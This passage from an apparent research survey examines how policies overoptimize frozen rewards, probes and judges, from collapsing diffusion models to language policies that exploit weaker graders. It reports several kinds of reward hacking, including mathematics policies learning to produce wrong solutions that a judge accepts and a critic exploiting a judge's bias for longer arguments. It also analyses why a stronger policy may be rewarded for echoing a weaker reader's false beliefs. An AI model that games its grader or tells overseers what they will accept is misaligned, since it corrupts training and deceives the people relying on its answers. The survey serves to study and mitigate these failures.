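Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) name two kinds of damage in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*: semantic collapse, in which images no longer show what the prompt asked for, and diversity collapse, in which they become too much alike. Both appear in four successive versions of a generator the researchers trained with DRaFT-1. As the aesthetic score rises, the subjects dissolve into abstract textures and the backgrounds converge on similar patterns.

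Diversity collapse can happen even when the reader scores every picture correctly. Suppose two pictures of a dog are equally likely before training, and the reader correctly scores them 7.1 and 7.0. By the tilting formula, the better one becomes $e^{0.1/\beta}$ times as likely as the other. This ratio is 2.7 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. With no penalty, as in the original DDPO and DRaFT experiments, the best policy produces only the top-scoring picture, however small its lead. DDPO also rescales the scores for each prompt, which magnifies small differences as the pictures become more alike.

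Semantic collapse reflects a fault in the reward, though perhaps not in the aesthetic predictor. The aesthetic score ignores the prompt, so the same picture maximizes it for a dog, a fox and a whale. Without a penalty, nothing in the objective keeps the images for the three prompts distinct. The predictor may accurately score the resulting texture as attractive, but the developer also wanted each image to show the animal in its prompt.

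Rewards that take the prompt into account have different effects. In their largest run, Clark and colleagues combined the aesthetic score with PickScore and HPSv2, two models that predict which image people would prefer for a given prompt. The trained generator almost always followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", while the original generator followed it less than half the time. But the trained generator also drew detailed pictures for prompts that called for a simpler style.

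A reward model that receives the prompt can still be overoptimized. Black and colleagues trained a generator on one such model, ImageReward, which also predicts human preferences, and used the aesthetic predictor as an outside check. For one of the four prompts, "four wolves in the park", the aesthetic score began to fall within 25,000 scored images.

### Measurements of the trade-off

Recent papers measure both kinds of damage. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score with 40 animal prompts. They used ImageReward to detect lost content and measured variety by the average LPIPS between pairs of generated images. LPIPS compares two images by their features in a neural network and is zero for identical images. Higher is better in every column of the table, and each figure is the average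 of three runs.

| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 5.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Variational method | 8.04 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Variational method with KL penalty | 6.99 | 1.13 | 0.58 |
| Search without training | 7.22 | 1.07 | 0.65 |

TDPO is a score-only method designed to reduce overoptimization. Lee and colleagues' variational method alternates between two phases. The first phase searches for good images by drawing several candidates at each denoising step and favouring those whose predicted final image scores well. The second trains the generator to make the images found more likely, and penalizes it heavily for neglecting any kind of image that the search found, which helps to preserve variety.

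The training lengths in this table differ. TDPO and the variational methods trained for 100 epochs, while the figures for DDPO and DRaFT come from the last checkpoint before overoptimization, in runs of up to 500 epochs for DDPO and 100 for DRaFT. The table therefore understates the damage DDPO and DRaFT do if training continues.

In these results, passing gradients through the reader made overoptimization arrive much sooner but did not clearly make each point of aesthetic score more damaging. DDPO gained 1.43 points and lost 0.17 of LPIPS, or 0.12 per point. DRaFT gained 1.82 points and lost 0.19, or 0.10 per point. ImageReward fell by 0.44 per point for DDPO and by 0.39 for DRaFT, but it varied so much between runs (standard deviations of 1.01 and 0.64) that these two figures are indistinguishable.

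Kang and colleagues compared the methods over longer runs, giving DDPO about as much computing time as their own method. DRaFT reached high aesthetic scores, but its prompt alignment and variety declined sharply. DDPO never scored as high but still lost variety quickly. A developer who avoids gradients through the probe therefore has more time to notice a problem, but images can lose variety even at modest scores.

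The search row has the same aesthetic score as DRaFT, 7.22, with no loss in prompt following or diversity. The original generator could therefore already produce varied pictures that follow the prompt and score 7.22, so reaching that score did not require DRaFT's losses on the other two measures.

### Comparison at an equal number of scores

Kang and colleagues also ran a comparison in which every method could request the same number of scores from the aesthetic predictor. Their own method estimates, at each denoising step, how well the finished image will score. A soft Q-function is the expected final reward from a given step minus the cost of later KL penalties, and they approximate it by

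$$Q(x_t, x_{t-1}) \approx \gamma^{\,t-1}\, r\big(\hat{x}_0(x_{t-1})\big),$$

where $\hat{x}_0$ is a one-step prediction of the finished image. The gradient of this estimate then updates a single denoising step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 50 steps, the first step has about 0.6% of the weight of the last, because early steps have little influence on the final image and the prediction is least reliable there.

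The table includes two competitors, PPO and SEIKO. PPO uses only the score and is closely related to DDPO, while SEIKO passes gradients through the reader, as DRaFT does. SEIKO and the soft Q method each appear in two versions, which handle uncertainty about the score differently. All the methods include a KL penalty. DreamSim is a second measure of variety.

| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | LPIPS | DreamSim |
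|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.63 | −1.35 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| SEIKO, bootstrap | 7.80 | −1.69 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| SEIKO, confidence bound | 7.49 | −1.08 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Soft Q, bootstrap | 7.87 | 1.14 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Soft Q, confidence bound | 7.87 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The two bootstrap rows have nearly the same aesthetic score, but their ImageReward scores differ by 2.83. A developer who watched only the aesthetic score would have considered the two generators equally good.

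SEIKO and the soft Q method train on a substitute for the aesthetic predictor, another small network on frozen CLIP features, which they fit to the scores they have requested from the predictor. Errors in the substitute cannot explain SEIKO's lost content, though, because the real predictor, which produced the aesthetic scores in the table, also gave SEIKO's images high scores.

The figures also show that content and variety can deteriorate separately. PPO and the first soft Q version have similar LPIPS values, 0.47 and 0.49, but PPO's images had mostly stopped following their prompts. In the earlier table, the variational method lost some variety while its ImageReward stayed level, and TDPO had the lowest LPIPS but a higher ImageReward than DRaFT. Measuring only content or only variety could therefore miss damage to the other.

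These comparisons use only three runs per setting, and PPO's ImageReward has a standard deviation of 1.30. Each paper introduces one of the winning methods, and the two share several authors, so neither independently confirms the other. The outside measures are also learned models. HPSv2 and PickScore are fine-tuned from an open CLIP network, so they may share some errors with a predictor built on CLIP. However, the printed images support the main finding, because readers can see without a learned model that an animal has turned into a texture.

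### A robot policy ranked by its own features

Robotics also needs rewards that are easy to compute, because a robot often learns only at the end of a task whether it has succeeded. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) tests in simulation whether features inside a robot policy could provide earlier feedback. The policy, Octo-Base, generates short sequences of movements by diffusion. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimize for it.

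The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry ideally corresponds to something recognizable. Some features varied with the task and its phase, and in a small pilot they were associated with success, so by the usual standards of interpretability they looked reasonable to reward.

At each decision, the experiment drew several candidate movements and chose the one with the highest feature score, without training the policy. This is much like best-of-n selection on text. The chosen movements scored much higher than randomly chosen ones, but the robot did not succeed more often.

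| Way of choosing movements | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Octo's normal operation | 4 of 4 |
| The researchers' own sampler | 3 of 4 |
| Highest feature score | 1 of 4 |
| Random candidate | 1 of 4 |
| Random features as the score | 1 of 4 |

The robot also succeeded only once when candidates were chosen at random, so the drop cannot be blamed on the features in particular. Choosing among candidates in this way may have disrupted the robot's control, whatever the criterion. The features gave no visible help, but the experiment does not establish that optimizing them did harm.

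The test also used only four episodes per method. Selection by the feature score succeeded in one, and the researchers' own sampler succeeded in three. If the two were equally good and four of the eight episodes succeeded, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 49% of the time. Octo's normal operation had already succeeded in all four of its episodes, so no selection method could have improved on that result.

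Unlike a frozen reader, this set-up uses features from the robot policy itself. But no model was being trained, so those features could not drift. A separate frozen copy of Octo would have given each candidate the same score in the same situation, so freezing the features would not have fixed this reward. The result resembles that of the vision-language probes, which ranked captions well on benchmarks but failed to pick better ones from the model's own samples.

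### Consequences for language models

DRaFT's speed does not carry over directly to ordinary language policies. An image is a continuous function of the generator's weights, so a gradient can pass from the score through the pixels to the weights. Sampling text breaks that path. A language policy trained on a frozen probe's score therefore learns without that gradient, as DDPO does, which makes overoptimization slower but does not prevent it.

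The design of the reward is a likelier explanation than slower training for why the Gemma policy in the hallucination experiment avoided collapse. Unlike the aesthetic reward, it took the question into account and included separate checks on legibility and topic. Slower training is not enough to explain the result, because Prasad and colleagues scored more than 230 times as many outputs as the 50,000 images in the corrected DDPO run. However, the two counts don't measure equivalent amounts of optimization, because the models, tasks and update sizes differ.

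Whether a policy's outputs are continuous also affects which errors it can reach. An image generator can shift every pixel slightly, and these shifts can add up to a large change in CLIP's embedding. In a related example, Clark and colleagues rewarded a generator for images that a fixed classifier labelled as a cat, but gave it prompts for other animals, such as a mouse. The generator kept the mouse's shape and added cat-like textures, which matched the classifier's known reliance on texture. A language policy can change its output only a token at a time, so some errors of this kind may be out of its reach, but nobody has measured how much protection that gives.

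The larger difference is that beauty can't be checked against a historical record. Anyone can look up which war the Romans were fighting in 66 CE, and an answer that names the Persian war is wrong regardless of taste. When DDPO turns a photograph of a dog into a painting, the predicted rating rises, and the people who supplied the ratings might well agree, since they gave artwork the highest marks. Whether this counts as exploitation depends on what the developer wanted.

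The image experiments are therefore strong evidence that training on one concept can destroy qualities the reader does not measure. They are weaker evidence that training makes a reader score its own concept inaccurately, because ImageReward and the other checks mix attractiveness with faithfulness to the prompt. For a factual-accuracy probe, the closest parallel to semantic collapse would be a policy that answers every question with true statements about something else.

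## When the policy knows more than the reader

Even a probe that measures the right concept on familiar kinds of text can only use what its network has learned. The grader that supplied labels for Prasad and colleagues could look up facts Gemma may not have learned, but the finished probe has to score new claims from what Gemma had learned by the time the researchers copied it. If Gemma never learned which war the Romans were fighting in 66 CE, its activations may reflect which answer sounds more plausible, but they contain nothing else that distinguishes Judaea from Persia. A truth probe therefore measures what the probed model represents as true, and Prasad and colleagues similarly describe its output as the model's belief about whether a concept applies.

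Rewarding a policy with a probe on a frozen copy of the model does little harm while the policy knows no more than the copy. The capability gap is the difference between what the policy knows or can do and what the frozen copy can represent and judge. Once this gap exists, the policy can lose reward for giving a correct answer.

### What the reward favours when the two disagree

Suppose the policy is right about 95% of yes-or-no claims and the reader about 80%, with independent errors. The policy earns 1 for each statement that the reader believes and 0 for any other. If it states its own view, it earns the reward when both are right or both are wrong:

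$$0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.77.$$

If the policy states whatever the reader believes, it can earn a reward of up to 1.00, depending on how well it predicts those beliefs, but only 80% of its claims are then true. The policy and the reader disagree on about 23% of claims. The policy alone is right on 19% of all claims, and the reader alone is right on 4%. A policy that always defers to the reader therefore corrects 4% of its claims and makes 19% false.

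The same reader would improve a weaker policy. A policy that is right only 70% of the time earns 0.62 by giving its own answer, and deferring to the reader raises its accuracy to 80%. In this example, rewarding agreement with the reader moves every policy towards 80% accuracy, whether it starts below or above that level.

Well-calibrated scores reduce the policy's incentive to defer to the reader but don't remove it. A calibrated reader that is right 80% of the time might give 0.8 to claims it classifies as true and 0.2 to claims it classifies as false. A policy that gives its own answers then averages 0.66, and one that defers by making only claims the reader classifies as true averages 0.80. Calibration also becomes a misleading check. While the policy gives its own answers, 99% of its claims that score 0.8 are true, but so are 83% of those that score 0.2, which makes the reader look badly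 calibrated. Once the policy defers, every claim scores 0.8 and exactly 80% are true, so the reader looks perfectly calibrated even though the policy's accuracy has fallen by 15 points.

A KL penalty protects less here than against rare misreadings. Suppose the policy gives the true statement of a claim a probability of 95%, but the reader scores it 0.2 and the false statement 0.8. The tilting formula multiplies the policy's odds of 19 to 1 by $e^{-0.6/\beta}$, so the two statements become equally likely at $\beta = 0.6/\log 19 \approx 0.20$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the probability of the true statement falls to about 0.01%. The same penalty held misread outputs to 4.5% in the earlier example because they started out rare and scored only 0.29 above the good ones.

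Giving way requires the policy to predict where the reader is wrong. If the policy could find no pattern in the reader's errors, contradicting its own view would earn an average reward of 0.23, and its best strategy would be to keep stating that view. Real errors usually follow a pattern. Suppose a fifth of the claims are about recent events, and the reader is right on 20% of those and 95% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 80%. A policy that has learned only this pattern can raise its reward by stating the opposite of its view on every claim about recent events.

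| What the policy states | Average reward | True claims |
|---|---|---|
| Its own view | 0.77 | 95% |
| The reader's view | 1.00 | 80% |
| Its own view, reversed on recent events | 0.88 | 77% |

The crude strategy leaves the policy less accurate than the reader. A policy initialized as a copy of the reader is well placed to do better, because it started with the same beliefs.

### True claims, fine distinctions and missing concepts

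In the example, training penalizes true claims that the reader scores as false, which is only the most direct effect of a capability gap. More labels can help if the copy's activations contain the relevant fact and the probe has failed to use it, but more labels of the same kind will not help if the copy never learned the fact.

A gap can also leave the reader unable to detect differences in quality. Suppose two answers name the Jewish revolt in Judaea, but one gets a date slightly wrong, and the reader scores both 0.90. Other parts of the reward, or chance, then determine which becomes more common. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from school mathematics. The task was to find the total number of pictures three people drew. The policy correctly worked out the three numbers as 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. A frozen language-model judge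 with 7 billion parameters scored the answer 0.82 and accepted it.

The probed model may also lack the concept. A probe's score depends only on the activations, so two outputs that produce the same activations get the same score, no matter how many labels the researchers collect. Different texts rarely produce identical activations, but the differences may have nothing to do with the concept. For example, a model trained before a scientific discovery may have no feature that separates a correct account of it from a confused one. A probe fitted on such accounts would have to rely on features that correlate with correctness, such as style.

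It is hard to tell from a model's answers whether it lacks a concept. Prasad and colleagues cite several studies in which models internally tracked concepts they could not accurately describe. A probe can therefore sometimes detect concepts that the model's answers don't reveal, which narrows but does not close the gap between what the policy has learned and what a reader can detect.

### How a copy falls behind

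When the reader is a copy of the initial policy, the knowledge gap between them starts near zero. The reader may even have a slight advantage at first, because its probe can use information that the policy doesn't reliably express.

The copy then stays fixed while the policy can keep learning. Further training on new documents, or on math and code problems whose answers can be checked exactly, gives the policy knowledge and skills that the copy lacks. Tools have a similar effect without changing any weights. A policy that looks up the Roman war online can answer correctly even if neither network learned the fact, but the copy still has to score the answer using what it learned before it was frozen. Longer reasoning can also give the policy an advantage if the copy reads only the conclusion. Showing the copy the retrieved documents or the reasoning would give it more information, but would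 also give the policy more text it could use to mislead the copy. A developer can instead move the probe to a newer model, though this creates other problems.

Prasad and colleagues trained the policy for 360 steps on the probe-based reward alone, without giving it search tools. The gap between what the policy knew and what the reader knew probably stayed small, so their good result is weak evidence of what happens when that gap grows.

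In an experiment at Google DeepMind, the policy did become better at the task than its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller, frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether to accept the policy's final answer, and the reward was the share of votes that accepted it. The judge never saw the policy's private reasoning. When the judge solved the validation problems itself, it got 66.7% right. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

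### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, deals with a closely related problem. It describes a hypothetical AI that protects a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given sequence of actions. The AI then searches for actions whose forecast video looks good to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera while the video still looks fine. But the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, or it could not forecast what the camera will show afterwards. The problem is how to get the predictor to report that knowledge.

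A natural approach is to train a reporter, an extra output attached to the predictor's internal computation, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the correct answers in cases they can understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms, for example by finding which object occupies each position in space and checking whether the diamond is inside the vault. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

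If people label every training case correctly, the two reporters give identical answers on the training data, so the labels cannot favour one over the other. Any mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them. The reporters give different answers only in cases that people cannot judge, and those cases have no reliable labels.

Researchers have proposed ways to favour the direct translator without such labels, but these have weaknesses too. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are more variable or harder to predict. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would vary with that state without reporting the information it contains.

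With a frozen reader, the policy can learn to simulate the frozen copy, as the reporter in the SmartVault example could simulate a person. The incentive to simulate is clearer here than in the SmartVault, where Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would find, because an honest reporter and a simulator fit the labels equally well. In the example where the policy is 95% accurate and the reader is 80% accurate, the policy earns 1.00 by stating the reader's beliefs and 0.77 by stating the truth as it sees it, so the reward favours simulation.

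The comparison also shows a drawback of freezing. The SmartVault reporter reads the internal state of the more knowledgeable model, where the missing facts are. A frozen reader reads only its own copy of the model, which prevents drift but means the reader has no access to anything the policy learns later. A probe on the policy's own activations could in principle use that new knowledge.

This is an argument about what could go wrong, with no estimate of how often. Christiano and colleagues look for training strategies that work in the worst case, so they reject a strategy if they can describe one plausible way for it to fail.

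### Experiments that vary the policy

No published experiment appears to have trained policies of different strengths against the same frozen concept probe. The closest evidence comes from hand-written rewards, reward models and language-model judges.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found the clearest signs that stronger policies exploit a fixed reward more. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks involving traffic, pandemic policy, blood sugar and an Atari game. They trained networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped abruptly once the network passed a certain size.

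In one of the traffic tasks, a policy controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true aim is to keep commutes short, but the reward measures average speed. Smaller networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car before the merge, which kept the many cars on the highway moving fast but left the merging car stuck. A developer who tested only small networks would have had no warning of this behavior.

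However, greater capability sometimes helped. In the Atari game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's own score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. A stronger policy does harm only if the flawed reward gives a higher score to a bad strategy that weaker policies cannot find or carry out.

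Gao and colleagues compared language policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both trained against a reward model with 12 million parameters. The gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to overoptimize faster. The larger policy started with a better gold score and gained less. The pattern was similar with a reward model of 3 billion parameters.

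Two sizes are too few to show a trend, and in the main comparison both policies were already at least 100 times larger than the reward model. Gao and colleagues also say their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the reward model strategically, and they warn that their curves may stop holding for models that are.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also finds that policy size has little effect on exploitation. In its experiments, a language-model judge checks medical answers against a list of criteria, and exploitation is measured as the share of newly credited criteria that three stronger models unanimously reject. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters alike. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between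 15% and 21% for the smallest policy. Judge quality mattered far more than policy size, though it is unclear whether even the largest policy had more medical knowledge than GPT-4o-mini.

Two other papers give conflicting evidence. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that visible reward hacking appeared only above a certain model size in its environment. Its measure of hacking was 0.48 at 7 billion parameters and 0.65 at 14 billion. A separate measure of how well the models could describe the evaluator and its weaknesses rose from 0.62 to 0.78. This fits the idea that a policy needs to predict its reader to exploit it.

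By contrast, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a 6.9-billion-parameter policy to write summaries, using a reward model initialized from a 1-billion-parameter model. The policy's win rate rose from 46.4% to 87.3%. A 1-billion-parameter policy ended at 28.6% under the same outside judge. The larger policy did not collapse, but this result comes from a single run, and the preference labels for the smaller policy came from a different model.

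### Separating the gap from the reader's own quality

Weakening a reader widens the gap between what it and the policy know, but it also makes the reader worse regardless of the policy, so most experiments cannot separate the two effects. Wang tried to separate them by training two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against several frozen judges. Each judge was given a school mathematics problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer. Its preference for "Yes" over "No" determined the reward. The acceptance threshold was set so that each judge initially accepted 80% of correct solutions. The table covers the four judges that scored both policies. Its last two columns give the share of wrong solutions each judge accepted before training and in steps 101 to 150.

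| Judge | AUC, 0.5B policy | AUC, 1.5B policy | Wrong answers accepted, 0.5B | Wrong answers accepted, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.677 | 45% → 99% | 56% → 98% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.762 | 0.697 | 45% → 91% | 54% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 0.808 | 27% → 86% | 36% → 78% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 0.873 | 16% → 47% | 22% → 54% |

The final acceptance rates differ much more between judges than between policies. Wang also compared pairings for which we would expect opposite results depending on whether the judge's lead over the policy or the judge's own quality mattered more. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was further ahead of the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge was ahead of the larger one. Yet the small policy passed Wang's lower threshold for fooling the judge after about 17 steps, compared with about 45 for the larger policy. If the judge's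 lead determined how soon exploitation began, the small policy should have taken at least as long as the larger one.

The AUC columns show a different effect of policy strength. Before any training, all four judges ranked the larger policy's solutions less accurately than the smaller one's. A stronger policy's mistakes may be harder to spot. If so, the gap between policy and reader has its effect by making a fixed reader less accurate as the policy improves.

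Wang's results are preliminary, with only two to four runs per pairing and too few pairings (12) to separate the two explanations statistically. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction. The one judge smaller than its policy solved nearly as many problems as the policy did, so the study hardly tests a policy that knows more than its reader.

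These experiments suggest that policy strength matters most when an exploit takes skill, as blocking the merge did. Writing a fluent solution with a wrong sum takes no special skill, so even a policy with half a billion parameters can find many such errors. In these cases, the reader's quality largely determines how far the policy can exploit it.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

A strong policy can sometimes surpass the weak reader that supervises it. Wang describes weak-to-strong research as the study of what a weaker supervisor can elicit from a stronger model, the student. If the supervisor's errors look random to the student, the student does best by following the rule that is usually right, and can end up more accurate than its supervisor. If the student can predict the errors, it does best by reproducing them.

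Trained against the frozen judge alone, the DeepMind policy reached a peak accuracy of 72.6%, about six points above the judge's own accuracy as a solver. With further training, the policy learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the correct answers. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the weak judge brought out much of the policy's ability but could not keep its accuracy at the peak. Weakening the judge further made the exploitation faster, but that experiment can't separate the effect of the gap between policy and judge from the effect of the judge's quality.

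Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, studied supervision in which the probe grows along with the policy. They simulated a cheap labeller who prefers a lie to the truth 73% of the time, unless a linear probe flags the lie and sends it to a more careful labeller. The labels train a reward model, which trains the policy. When the probe caught 99% of lies in the labelling data, the share of undetected lies in the final policy's answers fell from 34% at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion.

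This is encouraging for developers who can put a new probe on each new model, but it does not test a probe that stays fixed while the policy grows. The probe, the reward model and the policy were all the same size in each run, and the probe's score was never itself the reward. However, when the probe caught 80% of lies or fewer, larger reward models learned the cheap labeller's preference for undetected lies more accurately than smaller ones. Larger final policies still lied less, which Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute to larger models being more honest before reinforcement learning. A more capable model can therefore learn a supervisor's errors more accurately, even when other effects hide this in the final result.

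### Whether judging is easier than producing

One reply to these concerns is that a reader doesn't need to match the policy, because recognizing a good answer is often easier than producing one. A person can check a completed crossword without being able to solve it. People in the SmartVault example can judge the predicted outcome of a plan they could never have designed. The DeepMind policy's six-point lead over the judge that helped train it is direct evidence for this reply.

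How far the reply applies depends on how much the reader can check. A reader can test each step of a mathematical solution. To judge a bare answer to the question about Rome, though, the reader needs much the same fact that the policy needs to give it. Recognizing the right name may be easier than recalling it, but a copy that never learned about the Judaean revolt cannot recognize that name as the answer.

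Judging well also takes work that a reader skips when it scores a solution immediately. Wang's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge could solve 60.5% of the test problems when it worked through them. As a judge it answered with a single word, and its AUC on the similarly capable policy's solutions was only 0.677. If it had worked through each problem first and accepted only solutions that matched its final answer, it would have accepted roughly 60% of the correct ones. Its AUC would then have been between 0.75 and 0.80, provided that no more than a tenth of the wrong solutions also matched. This estimate assumes that the judge is equally likely to solve a problem whether or not the policy did. A probe is more like the one-word judge, because it scores the text from activations that the network computes while reading, with no chance to work through the problem.

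Even when judging is easier on average, training can still find cases where it is hard. Even the best judge in Wang's table came to accept more than twice the share of wrong solutions it had accepted at the start.

Helping the judge can restore some of the advantage. Kenton and colleagues also trained the same model as a critic, which argued against each solution before the frozen judge voted. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, recovering 45% of the difference between the judge-only run and training on correct answers. But the critic could exploit the judge too, because the judge favoured longer arguments. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's arguments grew long and it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors in full.

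## Limiting how far the policy moves from familiar outputs

A developer who cannot improve the probe can still keep the policy mostly to the kinds of output the probe scores correctly. Some methods penalize unfamiliar outputs or lower their scores, and others change the training updates.

### KL penalties and early stopping

The most common restriction is the KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes its main purpose as limiting the harm from reward errors by keeping the policy close to the distribution the reward model was trained on. Developers often adjust the penalty's coefficient, $\beta$, during training to hold the KL divergence near a target.

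However, the penalty measures distance from the starting policy, whose outputs may not resemble the probe's training data. The two were similar for the reward probes of Prasad and colleagues. For the deception probe of Wong and colleagues, the policy's programs already differed from the probe's training data before policy training began.

KL divergence also does not depend on how the probe scores the outputs that become more common. Suppose 5% of the starting policy's answers begin by restating the question, and training raises this to 100%. The KL divergence is $\log 20 \approx 3.0$, although the change is harmless. The same divergence could also raise an output that the probe scores wrongly from 0.01% of answers to about 40%.

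Early stopping, which ends training before true quality falls, can preserve most of the benefit. It requires measuring true quality, because the reader score keeps rising even as quality falls. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 1-billion-parameter policy learned to summarize posts under a KL penalty, and a larger reward model compared its summaries with human-written ones. The policy won 15.7% of comparisons before training, 55.8% at its best and 21.0% at the end.

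The decline can also be sudden. In *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Stable Diffusion using a small frozen network on frozen CLIP embeddings as the reward. They had fitted this network to 255,490 images scored by LAION's aesthetic predictor, and they treated the predictor's scores as the truth. A vision-language model checked whether each generated image showed the subject of its prompt, and images that failed scored 0. The table shows successive versions of a generator trained with a KL penalty but no other protection.

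| Version | Average score after the check | Images that failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.79 | 0 of 400 |
| First | 6.23 | 0 of 400 |
| Second | 6.87 | 0 of 400 |
| Third | 6.48 | 50 of 400 |
| Fourth | 0.20 | 389 of 400 |

The images that passed the check still averaged about 7.4 in the third version and 7.3 in the fourth. LAION's predictor doesn't use the prompt, so someone looking only at its score could have missed the collapse.

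### When a large score costs little KL

A KL penalty limits exploitation only if large scores require a large KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that this depends on how often extreme errors occur. They write the score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the reader's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$, written $\bar F(x)$, shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

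$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\bar F(x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

If the score has a heavy tail under the starting policy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. To construct one, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of outputs scoring above it to $C/t$. Each of those outputs scores more than $t$, so the average score rises by about $C$ or more. The KL divergence is at most about

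$$\frac{C}{t}\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)},$$

which approaches zero as $t$ grows, because for a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$.

For example, suppose $\bar F(x) = x^{-3}$ for scores above 1. A policy that scores over a million on one in 10,000 answers gains at least 100 points on average, with a KL divergence of only about 0.003. With an exponential tail, $\bar F(x) = e^{-x}$, the same gain would require a KL divergence of at least 95.

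If the errors have a heavy tail and true quality has a light one, the policy gains almost no true quality, because it still writes its original kind of answer nearly all the time. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove only that such policies exist, and note that training may well find a different policy that also scores highly.

A probe score between 0 and 1 cannot have a heavy tail. Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in its average to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, or about 0.04 at a KL divergence of 0.003. This rules out large increases in the average score at very small KL divergences, but it does not rule out exploitation at larger ones, as in the worked example on tilting, which reached a KL divergence of 9.2.

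The raw score $w^\top h + b$ has no fixed limit, but it cannot strictly have a heavy tail, because a network with a limited context can read only finitely many texts. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a tail as effectively heavy if it follows a heavy-tailed pattern up to large enough scores. If the network rescales $h$ to a fixed length before the probe reads it, the raw score cannot exceed that length times the length of $w$, plus $b$. Otherwise, the developer would have to measure the tail.

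Kwa and colleagues examined how heavy the tails of the score distributions were for two reward models. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the scores from the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, looked roughly normally distributed. On 30,000 random token sequences, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, but it was unclear whether Starling's were. They then searched directly for high-scoring sequences. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its answers would have had a KL divergence of about 13 and gained less than 0.03 in average score. These results suggest light tails, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and they did not test probes.

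Light-tailed errors guarantee that weakening the KL penalty keeps improving quality only if the errors are independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent. They describe a reward model whose errors average zero at every level of quality but are large only for middling answers. Nearly all the very highest scores then go to middling answers, so stricter selection no longer finds the best ones. They conclude that KL penalties alone cannot explain why training on imperfect reward models works as well as it does.

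Forcing a score into a fixed range can also do harm when true quality has a heavy tail. For example, a stock-trading program would ignore huge gains and losses if its reward were clipped. This is less of a concern for factual accuracy, which does not vary over such a wide range.

### Lowering the score where the reader is uncertain

Conservative scoring addresses the mismatch between the starting policy and the probe's training data. It subtracts an estimate of the reader's uncertainty from the score, so the policy earns less for outputs unlike those the reader learned from. Uehara and colleagues brought this idea to diffusion models from offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed set of past data. Their objective is

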